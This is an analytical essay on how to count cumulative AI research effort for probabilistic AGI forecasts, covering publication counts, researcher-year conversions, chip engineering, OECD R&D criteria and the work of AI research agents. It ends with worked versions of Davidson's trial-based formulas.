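Many people take their figures from the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took English-language publications from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and ran an automatic classifier on details such as titles and abstracts. The classifier compares these details with a map of about 15,000 computer science topics, looking first for exact topic names and then for words with related meanings. It then removes outliers and adds the broader areas to which the remaining topics belong. Whether a paper on detecting objects in photographs counts as AI may therefore depend on where the map's designers put computer vision.

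The count covers journal articles, conference papers, books, dissertations and papers on sites such as arXiv. It rose from about 102,000 publications in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, when AI made up 40.9% of all computer science publications. That share is far above the 10% or 20% that Sinick and Muehlhauser found for the years up to 2010. AI has grown relative to the rest of computer science, but the two counts used different databases and rules, so the gap between them doesn't measure that growth.

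Earlier editions show how much a change of rules can affect the totals. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives about 200,000 AI publications for 2010, while its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives about 88,000, or 56% fewer. For 2021, the total drops from 496,000 to about 240,000. The 2024 edition includes a note that the numbers "differ slightly" from those of the year before.

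CSET supplied the data for both editions but changed its method in between. It stopped using China's main academic database and Dimensions, a large commercial database, and added OpenAlex and two other collections. It also replaced its classifier. For the 2023 edition, CSET searched for Chinese-language papers with a list of Chinese keywords. The main text of the 2024 edition still describes the count as covering papers in English and Chinese, but its appendix describes an English-language subset and mentions no Chinese search. The loss of Chinese papers probably explains much of the fall, though neither edition breaks down the fall by cause.

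The change also affected individual fields. In the 2023 edition, pattern recognition is the largest named field within AI, with about 59,000 papers in 2021. In the 2024 edition, it has about 20,000 in 2022, and machine learning has risen from 43,000 to 72,000. CSET assigned each paper to its highest-scoring field, and had changed how it scored them. Computer vision makes up 6% of the total in one edition and 9% in the other. Subtracting the computer vision papers wouldn't remove all vision research from the count, because many papers about images presumably score higher for pattern recognition or machine learning.

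Both editions also list control theory as a field within AI, with about 11,600 papers in 2021 and 9,200 in 2022. A forecaster who starts from these totals and then adds a share of control theory would count some papers twice.

The average growth rate hardly changes between editions. The 2023 edition's figures imply growth of 8.6% a year from 2010 to 2021, the 2024 edition's imply 8.8% from 2010 to 2022, and the 2026 edition's imply 8.8% from 2013 to 2024. Over a decade or so, the growth rate seems much more reliable than the count, at least when the same rules apply throughout the series. Joining one edition's early years to another's later ones would therefore mislead a forecaster. Going from 200,000 in 2010 to 242,000 in 2022, for example, would imply growth of only 1.6% a year.

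The type of publication matters more. According to the 2023 edition, the number of AI papers on sites such as arXiv grew almost 27-fold between 2010 and 2021, while the number of conference papers rose by 13%.

### From papers to researcher-years

A count of papers doesn't directly measure effort. The calculation for statistics assumed one researcher-year per paper, which was good enough for comparing shares roughly. A better conversion would remove duplicates, divide up shared authorship and allow for unpublished work.

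A paper may be counted more than once because it appears on arXiv, then at a conference and then in a journal, or because databases overlap. CSET merges records that match on details such as the title. Adding up national totals creates duplicates again. In the data behind Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper with authors in three countries counts once for each country, so the sum of the national totals is higher than the number of papers.

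The next step is to estimate the work per paper, which a forecaster can do by dividing the research staff of some typical laboratories by the number of papers they publish. Suppose a laboratory has 40 full-time researchers and publishes 80 papers in a year, half of them written equally with another laboratory. If each joint paper counts as half, the laboratory's share is 60 papers, and each took about 0.67 researcher-years. Counting the joint papers in full would give 0.5, and applying that figure to every paper in the field would underestimate the effort by a quarter.

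If a database identifies individual authors, a forecaster can count people instead of papers. Suppose a researcher wrote three papers in a year: one on AI with one colleague, another on AI with three colleagues, and one on a different subject with three colleagues. If each paper is split equally among its authors, her shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, so AI accounts for three quarters of her output. If she spends half her working time on research and the rest on teaching, she contributes 0.375 researcher-years to AI. Counting her as one AI author would credit her with a full year.

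Equal shares are only a convention. The 2023 AI Index used them to divide important AI systems among countries, giving every paper the same total weight, and Stanford HAI called the choice arbitrary. It mentions giving more weight to papers with more authors as one alternative. This seems better for measuring effort, since a paper by 50 people probably took more work than a paper by two.

Some research never leads to a paper, either because the project failed or because the employer kept it secret. The laboratory method already counts failed projects, since the 40 researchers include those whose work came to nothing. Any further allowance should therefore cover only groups that publish little, such as some company teams.

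Zhou and colleagues' collection of 4.4 million papers can serve as an example because it covers the whole period since Dartmouth. The 23% in the table comes from their expert test, and the other adjustments are assumptions.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1956 to 2023 | 4.43 million | 4.43 million |
| Remove papers that are not about AI (23% or none) | 3.41 million | 4.43 million |
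| Remove duplicates (10% or none) | 3.07 million | 4.43 million |
| Multiply by researcher-years per paper (0.3 or 1) | 0.92 million | 4.43 million |
| Allow for groups that publish little (add 20% or 100%) | 1.1 million | 8.9 million |

The high estimate is eight times the low one, and niplav's mean of 1.7 million researcher-years falls between them. Effort per paper accounts for more of the range than any other step, so a forecaster with limited time should refine that estimate first. Staff and publication lists from a few dozen laboratories would help more than a better way of finding duplicates.

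The laboratories should come from several decades, because effort per paper has probably changed. Sinick and Muehlhauser cite studies suggesting that scientists have become less productive on several measures, including the number of co-authors per paper. If an AI paper took 0.4 researcher-years in 1970 and takes 0.8 now, annual research effort has grown by twice the factor that the annual number of papers has.

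## Deciding whether chip engineering is research effort or a separate input

Chip engineers publish little, and AI benefits from their work mainly through faster and cheaper machines. A forecaster can therefore either count the engineers' researcher-years or leave them out and measure the computing power they made available, a choice that doesn't exist for statistics or computer vision.

### From games to neural networks

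An ordinary processor (CPU) handles complicated instructions a few at a time and gets its data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks need a very large number of simple calculations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units takes a million multiplications for each training example, and these can all be done at the same time. Video games are similar, because a screen has millions of pixels that need much the same arithmetic. A graphics processor (GPU) therefore contains many small processors that work in parallel.

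Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives an example of the difference GPUs made. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Engineers had already tried to build special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of those that became operational, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited symbolic AI better than neural networks. A few promising neural network chips followed, but they had too few buyers to pay for repeated redesigns. Graphics chips for games did have enough buyers, and NVIDIA's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* traces the company's AI business back to demand for 3D graphics and the size of the games market.

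Some of the later engineering did have AI as its purpose:

| Work | Original purpose | What it does for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors and better manufacturing | Faster, cheaper electronics of every kind | Lowers the cost of all computing |
| GPUs before 2007 | Games and animation | Carry out many simple calculations at once |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming tools (2007) | Scientific and other general computing | Lets researchers run their own programs on GPUs |
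| cuDNN, a library for CUDA (2014) | Neural networks | Supplies fast versions of the standard operations |
| Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU (in use from 2015) | Neural networks | Devotes most of a chip to multiplying tables of numbers |
| Tensor cores in NVIDIA's GPUs (2017) | Mainly neural networks | Multiply small blocks of numbers in one step |

A TPU needs the same advanced factories as a phone chip, so counting only the last three rows as AI research would leave out most of the engineering behind the TPU.

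### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She calls this the "hardware lottery". Her main example is deep neural networks. She attributes much of the long delay before they worked well to unsuitable hardware.

She thinks specialised chips make the problem worse. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so companies design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, for example, a design from 2017, were meant to help image recognition handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the networks behind most language models. Chips built for transformers could discourage work on alternatives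 that might be better in the long run.

If Hooker is right, chip engineering clearly passes the contribution test. Her argument is also a reason to give early failures less weight, as a start date of 2000 does. It is hard to say how much less because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

AI research in turn influences chip development. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for those chips. Some of the recent growth in computing power is therefore a result of AI research, which makes it harder to treat the two as independent inputs.

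### Counting the engineers or their results

A chip engineer's work helps AI by improving the machines that run it. If a forecast already includes the computing power of those machines, adding the engineer's work to the research total counts it twice.

Davidson measures computing power separately from his researcher-based trials by defining a compute trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He would have preferred to use the total computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. Compute trials follow the same reasoning as percentage trials, with the largest amount of computation replacing cumulative research.

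To get a first-trial probability for compute trials, Davidson estimates how many doublings of computation are as likely to produce AGI as one doubling of cumulative research. He calls this number X and settles on about 5. The table gives his results for the chance of AGI by 2036, starting from a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year.

| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
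|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| $100 billion | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |

Companies have already spent more than $100 million on single training runs, so the first row is out of date. Davidson's overall figure for compute trials is 15%, because he also considers estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution, some of which imply a late start date.

Computation per training run has grown because computation became cheaper and developers spent more on it. Davidson assumes that the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest run rose from $1 to $4.6 million, the cost of OpenAI's GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in price accounts for about 62% of the growth and the extra spending for 38%. A count of chip engineers can reflect only the fall in price. This is a good reason to measure computing power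 directly, provided the forecaster accepts that, under this measure, a company can produce trials just by spending more.

Among his ideas for future research, Davidson also suggests combining the two inputs. A trial would be a 1% rise in

L^α × C^(1−α),

where L is labour, C is computing power, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets their relative importance. Here L can stand for cumulative researcher-years, to match his percentage trials.

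Suppose that over ten years AI's cumulative effort rises from 100,000 to 200,000 researcher-years, cumulative chip engineering rises from 100,000 to 400,000 researcher-years, and the largest amount of computation rises 32-fold. If α is 0.8, C contributes a factor of 32^0.2, or 2. If L covers only AI researchers, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, so the joint measure rises 3.5-fold. The next table compares this with two versions that also add the engineers to L.

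| What L includes | Rise in L | Rise in the joint measure | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 125 |
| AI researchers and chip engineers | 3-fold | 4.8-fold | 158 |
| The same, if chip engineering rises only to 120,000 | 1.6-fold | 2.9-fold | 107 |

Double counting adds 33 trials in the second row but removes 18 in the third. As with statistics, adding a slow-growing group makes L grow more slowly. With absolute trials, double counting can only increase the number.

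Davidson's own forecast mostly avoids this problem because he makes separate forecasts from calendar years, research and computing power. He then combines them, initially weighting each equally. Adding chip engineers to the research forecast would not count anyone twice within it, but hardware would then influence two of the three forecasts.

Software such as cuDNN reduces the time chips spend idle, and whether to count its developers in L depends on how C is measured. If C is the number of operations that a training run actually performed, it already includes this benefit, so the developers should not be counted in L. If C is calculated from the chips' advertised speed, it leaves the benefit out, and there is a case for counting the developers as researchers.

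### Dividing progress between researchers and machines

Anyone who uses the joint measure needs a value for α. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled the output of AI research as

output = productivity × K^0.20 × L^0.80,

where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of people in relevant occupations. (They attach the letter α to computing power, the reverse of Davidson's use.) They did not choose the exponents to fit the history of AI. In the standard economic model, an input's exponent equals its share of income when each input earns what it contributes, and American research organisations pay about 80% of their income, after the cost of supplies, to employees.

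The model helps explain why AI papers and patents double only about every ten years while computing power doubles about every two. K has an exponent of 0.2, so five doublings of K produce one doubling of output, before counting any growth in the number of researchers. The model fits scores on AI tests less well, as these have doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this is partly because they assume AI uses a constant share of all computing, when its share has probably risen a great deal.

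Hardware's share of the progress depends on how fast computing power and the number of researchers grow, so an exponent of 0.2 does not mean that hardware caused a fifth of it. Over ten years, computing power would contribute one doubling of output in this model. If the number of researchers grew by 3.5% a year, they would contribute about 0.4 of a doubling, and hardware would account for 71% of the progress. If their number grew by 11% a year, they would contribute 1.2 doublings, and hardware's share would fall to 45%. A split between hardware and people calculated for one period therefore can't simply be applied to another.

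However, the exponents can give a value for X, because one doubling of L raises output as much as four doublings of K (0.80/0.20 = 4). Davidson reached a similar figure from an OpenAI study of image recognition. The study found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 doublings of efficiency, while cumulative AI research probably doubled once. He notes that this may underestimate X, since researchers also contribute in other ways, such as inventing new kinds of network.

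The estimates of 4 and 5.5 are encouragingly close, but neither is secure. The 4 is based on research organisations in general, where salaries are the main cost. For a company that divided its budget equally between staff and computing, the same reasoning would give exponents of 0.5 and an X of 1. In Davidson's table, lowering X from 5 to 1 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.0% to 13% in the first row and from 13% to 22% in the second.

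These studies can justify a weight for computing power, but they can't show how many chip engineers belong in a count of researchers. The model multiplies its two inputs, so output falls to zero if either is missing, and there is no natural way to divide the credit between them. The history doesn't make that division any clearer. Hooker attributes the success of deep networks on GPUs partly to the chips and partly to methods for spreading the training across them.

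### How Bloom and colleagues counted chip research

A forecaster without a separate measure of computing power may still want to count chip engineers, but paper counts are a poor guide to their number. Hooker notes that the number of hardware publications has stayed fairly steady while machine learning papers have multiplied, and that chip companies guard their results closely.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, instead used spending to measure how much research it took to sustain Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, then divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A firm that spent $10 million when that income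 was $50,000 counted as 200 researchers.

Many of these firms also did other research, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of it concerned semiconductors. Their narrow version multiplies each firm's research budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The broad version counts the whole research budget of specialist chip firms and adjusts for patents only at conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the figures for conglomerates and for newer firms that make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

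| Version | Increase in research effort, 1971 to 2014 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with some firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Broad, with some firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The versions that cover the whole industry differ by a factor of about three. The Intel figure is far higher because Intel was a new company in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. For this reason, Bloom and colleagues included firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild. Someone who measured AI research by tracing today's leading laboratories back to their founding would get an inflated figure for the same reason.

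The estimated growth in chip research depends on how older firms are counted. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues reported a baseline increase of 78-fold, and their alternative industry totals gave increases from 25-fold to 89-fold. That draft left out several large companies, including AT&T and IBM, because their chip research was hard to separate from their other research. By September, Bloom and colleagues had used patent data to include conglomerates, and the baseline increase was 18-fold. Intel's share of chip research in 1971 fell from 2.7% to 0.4% between the two versions, which suggests that the later version included several times as much early research. The published 2020 article kept the 18-fold figure.

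This is the closest precedent for counting research across an unclear boundary, and a count of AI research could also report narrow and broad versions side by side. The patent weights would need changing, though, because they rely on a patent class for semiconductor devices, which leaves out much of the processor design and software that matters most to AI.

### How many researcher-years are at stake

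NVIDIA spent 8.6% of its revenue on research and development in the year to January 2026, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, or about $18.6 billion. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) gives $6.3 billion for the three months to April 2026, 58% more than a year earlier.

NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts the median employee's pay at $282,050. Dividing the year's research spending by this figure, much as Bloom and colleagues did with average income, gives 66,000 researchers. But NVIDIA had only about 27,000 research and development staff in January 2025, and it is unlikely to have doubled that number in a year. The method overcounts because research budgets also pay for prototypes, equipment and computing time. This matters less to Bloom and colleagues, who needed only the growth in effort, than to someone who needs a total. NVIDIA's research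 spending in the year to January 2025 was about $480,000 per member of its research staff, which is a better figure for converting spending into a number of researchers.

American chip companies spent about $59 billion on research and development in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. At $480,000 per person per year, that is roughly 125,000 researcher-years. niplav's mean estimate of AI's cumulative effort is 1.7 million researcher-years. If that total grows by 11% a year, the latest year contributed about 170,000. Counting every American chip researcher would raise that year's total by almost three quarters, and including firms elsewhere, such as Samsung and TSMC, would raise it further.

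The early stock changes by much more. Suppose American chip research reached 125,000 researcher-years in 2023 and had always grown at Bloom and colleagues' baseline rate of 6.8% a year. Its cumulative effort would be 1.8 million researcher-years, including about 19,000 from before 1956. The table adds different shares of this effort to AI research, again assuming that AI had an early stock of 1,000 researcher-years.

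| Share of chip research included | Early stock in 1956 | Total in 2023 | Growth since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.7 million | 1,700-fold |
| 10% | 2,900 | 1.9 million | 640-fold |
| 100% | 20,000 | 3.5 million | 170-fold |

The figure of 19,000 is probably too high, since engineers at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor only in 1947. If the true figure were 5,000, including all chip research would give 590-fold growth instead of 170-fold.

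A single share for the whole period is also unrealistic. In the 1990s, NVIDIA made graphics chips for personal computers. In the three months to October 2026, it earned 93% of its revenue from data centres, where AI is now the main source of growth. Douglas and Verstyuk found that NVIDIA's revenue was equivalent to 1% of total American investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Revenue is only a rough guide to what engineers worked on, but it suggests a small share for most of the period and a large one for the past decade.

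Estimates based on computing power are much less sensitive to assumptions about the early years. Davidson's compute trials begin with the computation $1 would buy in 1956. When he raised that to $100, his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose by only about two percentage points.

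## Deciding who counts today: engineers, users of AI and AI systems

A growing field has done most of its work recently. If cumulative effort has grown at a steady annual rate g, half of it dates from the last

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. That is 6.6 years at Davidson's 11% and 3.8 years at 20%. A forecaster who counts up to the end of 2026 is therefore deciding mainly about people who have worked since 2020.

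By niplav's mean estimate, the latest year contributed about 170,000 researcher-years. If counting people more loosely doubled that year's figure, it would add 26 times as many researcher-years as the deliberately excessive allowance for cybernetics.

A rule for who counts can inflate the number of percentage trials if it lets in more people only in recent years. Doubling the counts for the last 6.6 years alone would raise the total by half, which adds about 41 trials. A rule can do this by accident, because some of the doubtful jobs, such as building products on language models, are new. A rule that doubled every year's count, including the years before 1956, would leave the number of trials unchanged, because the early stock would double too.

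### Five criteria for research

Government statisticians also have to separate research from the work around it. Many countries follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which counts an activity as research and development (R&D) only if it meets five criteria:

- **Novel:** it aims at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in the industry. Copying or reverse engineering a rival's product doesn't count.
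- **Creative:** it pursues original ideas that aren't obvious, which rules out routine changes.
- **Uncertain:** nobody can tell at the start exactly what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- **Systematic:** people plan it, budget for it and keep records.
- **Transferable:** other researchers could reproduce the results, even if only colleagues at the same company ever see them. Failed projects can meet this criterion.

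The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, applies the criteria to software and machine learning. It adds that a task that isn't research in itself still counts if an R&D project needs it. The table applies both documents' criteria to five jobs.

| Job | Is it R&D? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model (one of the most advanced) | Yes, if the methods are new | Whether work counts if it repeats a rival's secret results |
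| Running its data centre | Routine operation does not count, but solving a new technical problem does | How to divide the time of staff who serve both experiments and customers |
| Labelling data | Only as an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project | Whether labellers belong in a count of researchers |
| Building a product on the model | Usually not | How hard the technical problems must be |
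| Using the model to study proteins | Yes, if it aims at new findings | Whether it is AI research or biology |

Most model building is what the OECD calls experimental development, a kind of R&D that uses existing knowledge to create or improve a product while learning something new. But the same work can become routine as software automates more of it. Training a network to recognise objects in photographs was research in 2012, but a programmer can now do it with standard tools. A criterion that changes with the state of the art suits both kinds of count, because work that only repeats known methods hardly advances AI and is unlikely to lead to AGI.

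Secrecy makes novelty harder to judge. Suppose two laboratories independently develop the same training method and neither publishes it. On a strict reading, the second laboratory's work fails the novelty test because the method was already in use in the industry, even though its staff couldn't have known that. A forecaster should count the work of both, since both laboratories put in the same effort and faced the same uncertainty.

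The OECD divides R&D staff into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff. Someone who labels images for a research project could be on the R&D staff without being a researcher, so a count in researcher-years should leave labellers out. But if a laboratory buys the labels from a contractor, the cost becomes part of the laboratory's R&D spending, while the contractor reports no R&D. A forecaster who divides research budgets by the cost of a researcher to estimate researcher-years will therefore include some labelling unintentionally.

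For products, the OECD draft cites an American survey that excludes adapting software to a client, adding functions to existing programs, and writing new software with known methods. British tax guidance is less strict about combining standard technologies, which can qualify if a competent professional couldn't readily work out how to do it. Uncertainty about whether customers will buy the product doesn't count. That rule is hard to reconcile with one of the manual's own examples of experimental development, in which a start-up takes researchers' code and develops the business case for a marketing product.

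Companies don't always keep the records needed to apply these distinctions. Amazon told American regulators that it researches, designs, develops and maintains products at the same time, and that any separation of research from the other work would be imprecise.

The protein example shows that the criteria can establish whether something is research but not whether it is *AI* research. The OECD classifies research by the knowledge it draws on, what it studies, its methods and its area of application, which can place the same project in different fields. A biologist who uses a finished model to study proteins is doing biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed new neural network designs and also answered a biological question, so there is a case for counting its development as both AI and biology.

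A forecaster can use the five criteria to exclude routine work, but still has to apply the aim test or the contribution test to what remains. In an Australian government example, an imaginary company trains a model to find out which satellite images and weather data predict soil moisture, so that farmers know when to irrigate. The company can register the experiments as R&D because they are uncertain, systematic and capable of producing new knowledge. But nobody involved is trying to build AGI, and later AI systems are unlikely to depend on the results.

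### How far recent headcounts differ

The 2026 AI Index uses a broad rule. Stanford HAI calls the people it counts both "AI researchers and developers" and "AI authors and inventors". The data company Zeki identified them from research papers, datasets, new models and similar output. Their specialities include healthcare and bioinformatics, so the count probably includes many people who apply AI to other subjects. The count leaves out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

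The table compares this count with two older ones.

| Who counts | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI conferences | 2018 | 22,400 |
| American authors and inventors with a doctorate | 2025 | 93,000 |
| All American authors and inventors | 2025 | 220,520 |
| Authors and inventors in 21 countries | 2025 | 523,000 |
| People with machine learning skills, according to Diffbot | About 2018 | Over 700,000 |

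The widest count is 31 times the narrowest, and growth explains little of the gap because both counts date from about the same time. Growth does explain part of the 23-fold difference between the number of conference authors and the 21-country total. If the number of conference authors had kept rising by 19% a year, it would have reached about 76,000 in 2025, and the 21-country total would be 7 times that number.

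None of these figures measures full-time research. If all 523,000 people did only AI research, they would contribute three times as much in a year as niplav's mean estimate implies. If they spent a third of their time on it, the two figures would roughly agree.

Counting the staff of frontier laboratories comes closer to meeting the aim test, because several of these companies say they want to build AGI. But a laboratory's own figures may define researchers loosely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "researcher" for everyone in the research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A forecaster who combined such figures with a count of conference authors would be applying a looser definition to companies than to universities.

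### AI systems that do research

Until recently, it was safe to count only people as researchers, but laboratories now give a large share of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

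Engineers' productivity can rise by much less than the share of code written by AI would suggest. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code with little value.

OpenAI measured running time instead. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. Over the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

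*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do one part of research: designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. Each model worked on eight AI research problems, including choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model described its experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computation. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and their best attempt on each became the standard.

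Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every three months since then. The quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months throughout. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly for the expert's time.

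These problems were already defined and came with a quick, reliable way to score each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The best experts were also better than the models at recognising when an improvement might be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that people were more inventive.

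Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

### Three ways to treat the work of AI systems

A forecaster can ignore this work, convert it into researcher-years or treat it as computing power.

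One option is to count only people and treat AI agents as tools, like the programming languages and search engines that earlier researchers used. This fits the Frascati Manual, in which the OECD describes human input as inherent to creativity in R&D and requires every project to have a researcher. It also fits Davidson's growth model, in which the exponent φ already allows past progress to make researchers more productive. A forecaster who counts agents as researchers and also uses a value of φ that includes the agents' help counts the same benefit twice. But if a company runs a thousand more agents without hiring anyone, a count of people won't include the increase.

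Under the compute treatment, the chips that run the agents count towards computing power. *TasteVal* suits this treatment because it reports its results in units of computation. A system that is 2.3 times as efficient has the same effect as 2.3 times as much chip time. But Davidson's compute trials wouldn't capture the agents' work, since they depend only on the largest training run. The forecaster would need to measure all the computation used in AI research, and should then leave the agents out of the researcher count.

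The remaining treatment is to convert the agents' work into human-equivalent researcher-years. For example, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and uses agents at OpenAI's rate for a year. The agents then supply

1,000 × 3.1 × s × w

researcher-years, where s is the share of their running time that counts as research, and w is the amount of human work that an hour of agent time replaces.

Two cases from Anthropic give very different values of w. In one, Claude took about two hours to find and fix the cause of crashes in tens of thousands of training jobs, work that would normally take two to three days, so w is about 10. In the other, agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time.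 If each researcher worked 40 hours, an hour of agent time achieved about 0.4 times as much as an hour of human time. This estimate may be too low, because the last part of the gap was probably harder to close.

The value of s is just as uncertain. Fixing a crashed training run counts as research if a research project depends on it. Claude also made over 800 fixes that reduced errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that these fixes would have taken a person four years, but they don't count as research because they were routine maintenance.

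The next table shows the researcher-years added by the agents for each combination.

| Share that counts as research | w = 0.4 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 124 | 310 | 3,100 |
| 50% | 620 | 1,550 | 15,500 |
| 100% | 1,240 | 3,100 | 31,000 |

The largest result is 250 times the smallest, although every cell uses the same measurement of running time. The speed of progress offers a rough check on these results. According to a summary by Globaia, the independent AI evaluator METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

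In the growth model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at a given level of technology. If progress doubles in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI does the work of 800 extra researchers for every 1,000 people. The same calculation gives 240 extra researchers if progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 1,600 if it is 3 times as fast. This calculation combines one company's progress with another's use of agents, and its results would be higher if extra researchers got in one another's way. Even so, it suggests that the figures in the right-hand column are far too high.

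Large-scale use of agents is so recent that converting their work into researcher-years at a moderate rate barely changes the total to date. If agents had added 800 researcher-years for every 1,000 human ones across the whole field for half a year, they would have contributed 68,000 researcher-years. That is 4% of niplav's mean, or about 4 trials if each trial is a 1% increase in the total. The highest figure in the table would give 2.6 million researcher-years in six months, which is more than people have contributed since 1956 and equals 94 trials.

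The choice matters much more for future years. If people alone do the research and cumulative effort keeps growing by 11% a year, the next five years contain 52 percentage trials. If agents instead already do as much research as people, and their work per human researcher doubles every year, the same five years would contain 243.

Converting agents' work into researcher-years already uses some evidence of how AI systems compare with people, so a forecaster who then raises the probability of AGI because the agents are good at research would count that evidence twice. The conversion also becomes less useful as the agents improve. Research is a cognitive task, so a system that could do everything researchers do, at no greater cost, would already meet a large part of the definition of AGI. It seems best to keep people as the main count and report the agents' researcher-years separately, with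 the values of s and w beside them.

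## From the count to the number of trials

After deciding what counts as AI research and adding it up, a forecaster still has to divide the total into trials. They also have to decide how many failures to assume before the first real trial, which sets how hard AGI seemed at the start.

With one virtual success, the forecast depends on three numbers. F is the number of virtual failures, n is the number of real trials that have failed, and m is the number of trials in the period ahead. The chance of at least one success is

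m / (F + n + m).

This is the formula used earlier for start dates, with F in place of N − 1. All three numbers must be in the same unit.

With absolute trials, n and m are simply researcher-years. With percentage trials, the number of trials between an early stock and a later total is

ln(later total / early stock) / ln(1.01).

A tenfold rise therefore contains 231 trials, wherever it starts.

### Reproducing Davidson's forecasts

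Davidson got his forecasts from percentage trials without adding up any researcher-years. If a field's cumulative effort grows by the same percentage every year, each year contains the same number of trials, so he needed only the growth rate.

He started from his central estimate for calendar years, which has 299 virtual failures. He then asked how fast a typical field grows, and chose 4.3% a year. This was the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014, according to Bloom and colleagues. If AI had grown at that rate, his forecast would be the same as with calendar years. If AI grows at some other rate g, each year counts as k typical years, where

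k = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.043).

From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 years of failure, and another 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is therefore

16k / (299 + 80k).

At 11% growth, k is about 2.5, so the 64 past years count as 159 typical years and the next 16 count as 40. The forecast is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. It is 3% at 3% growth and 11% at 21% growth, in line with Davidson's published figures. A sevenfold difference in growth changes the forecast by a factor of only three and a half, because faster growth also means more trials have already failed.

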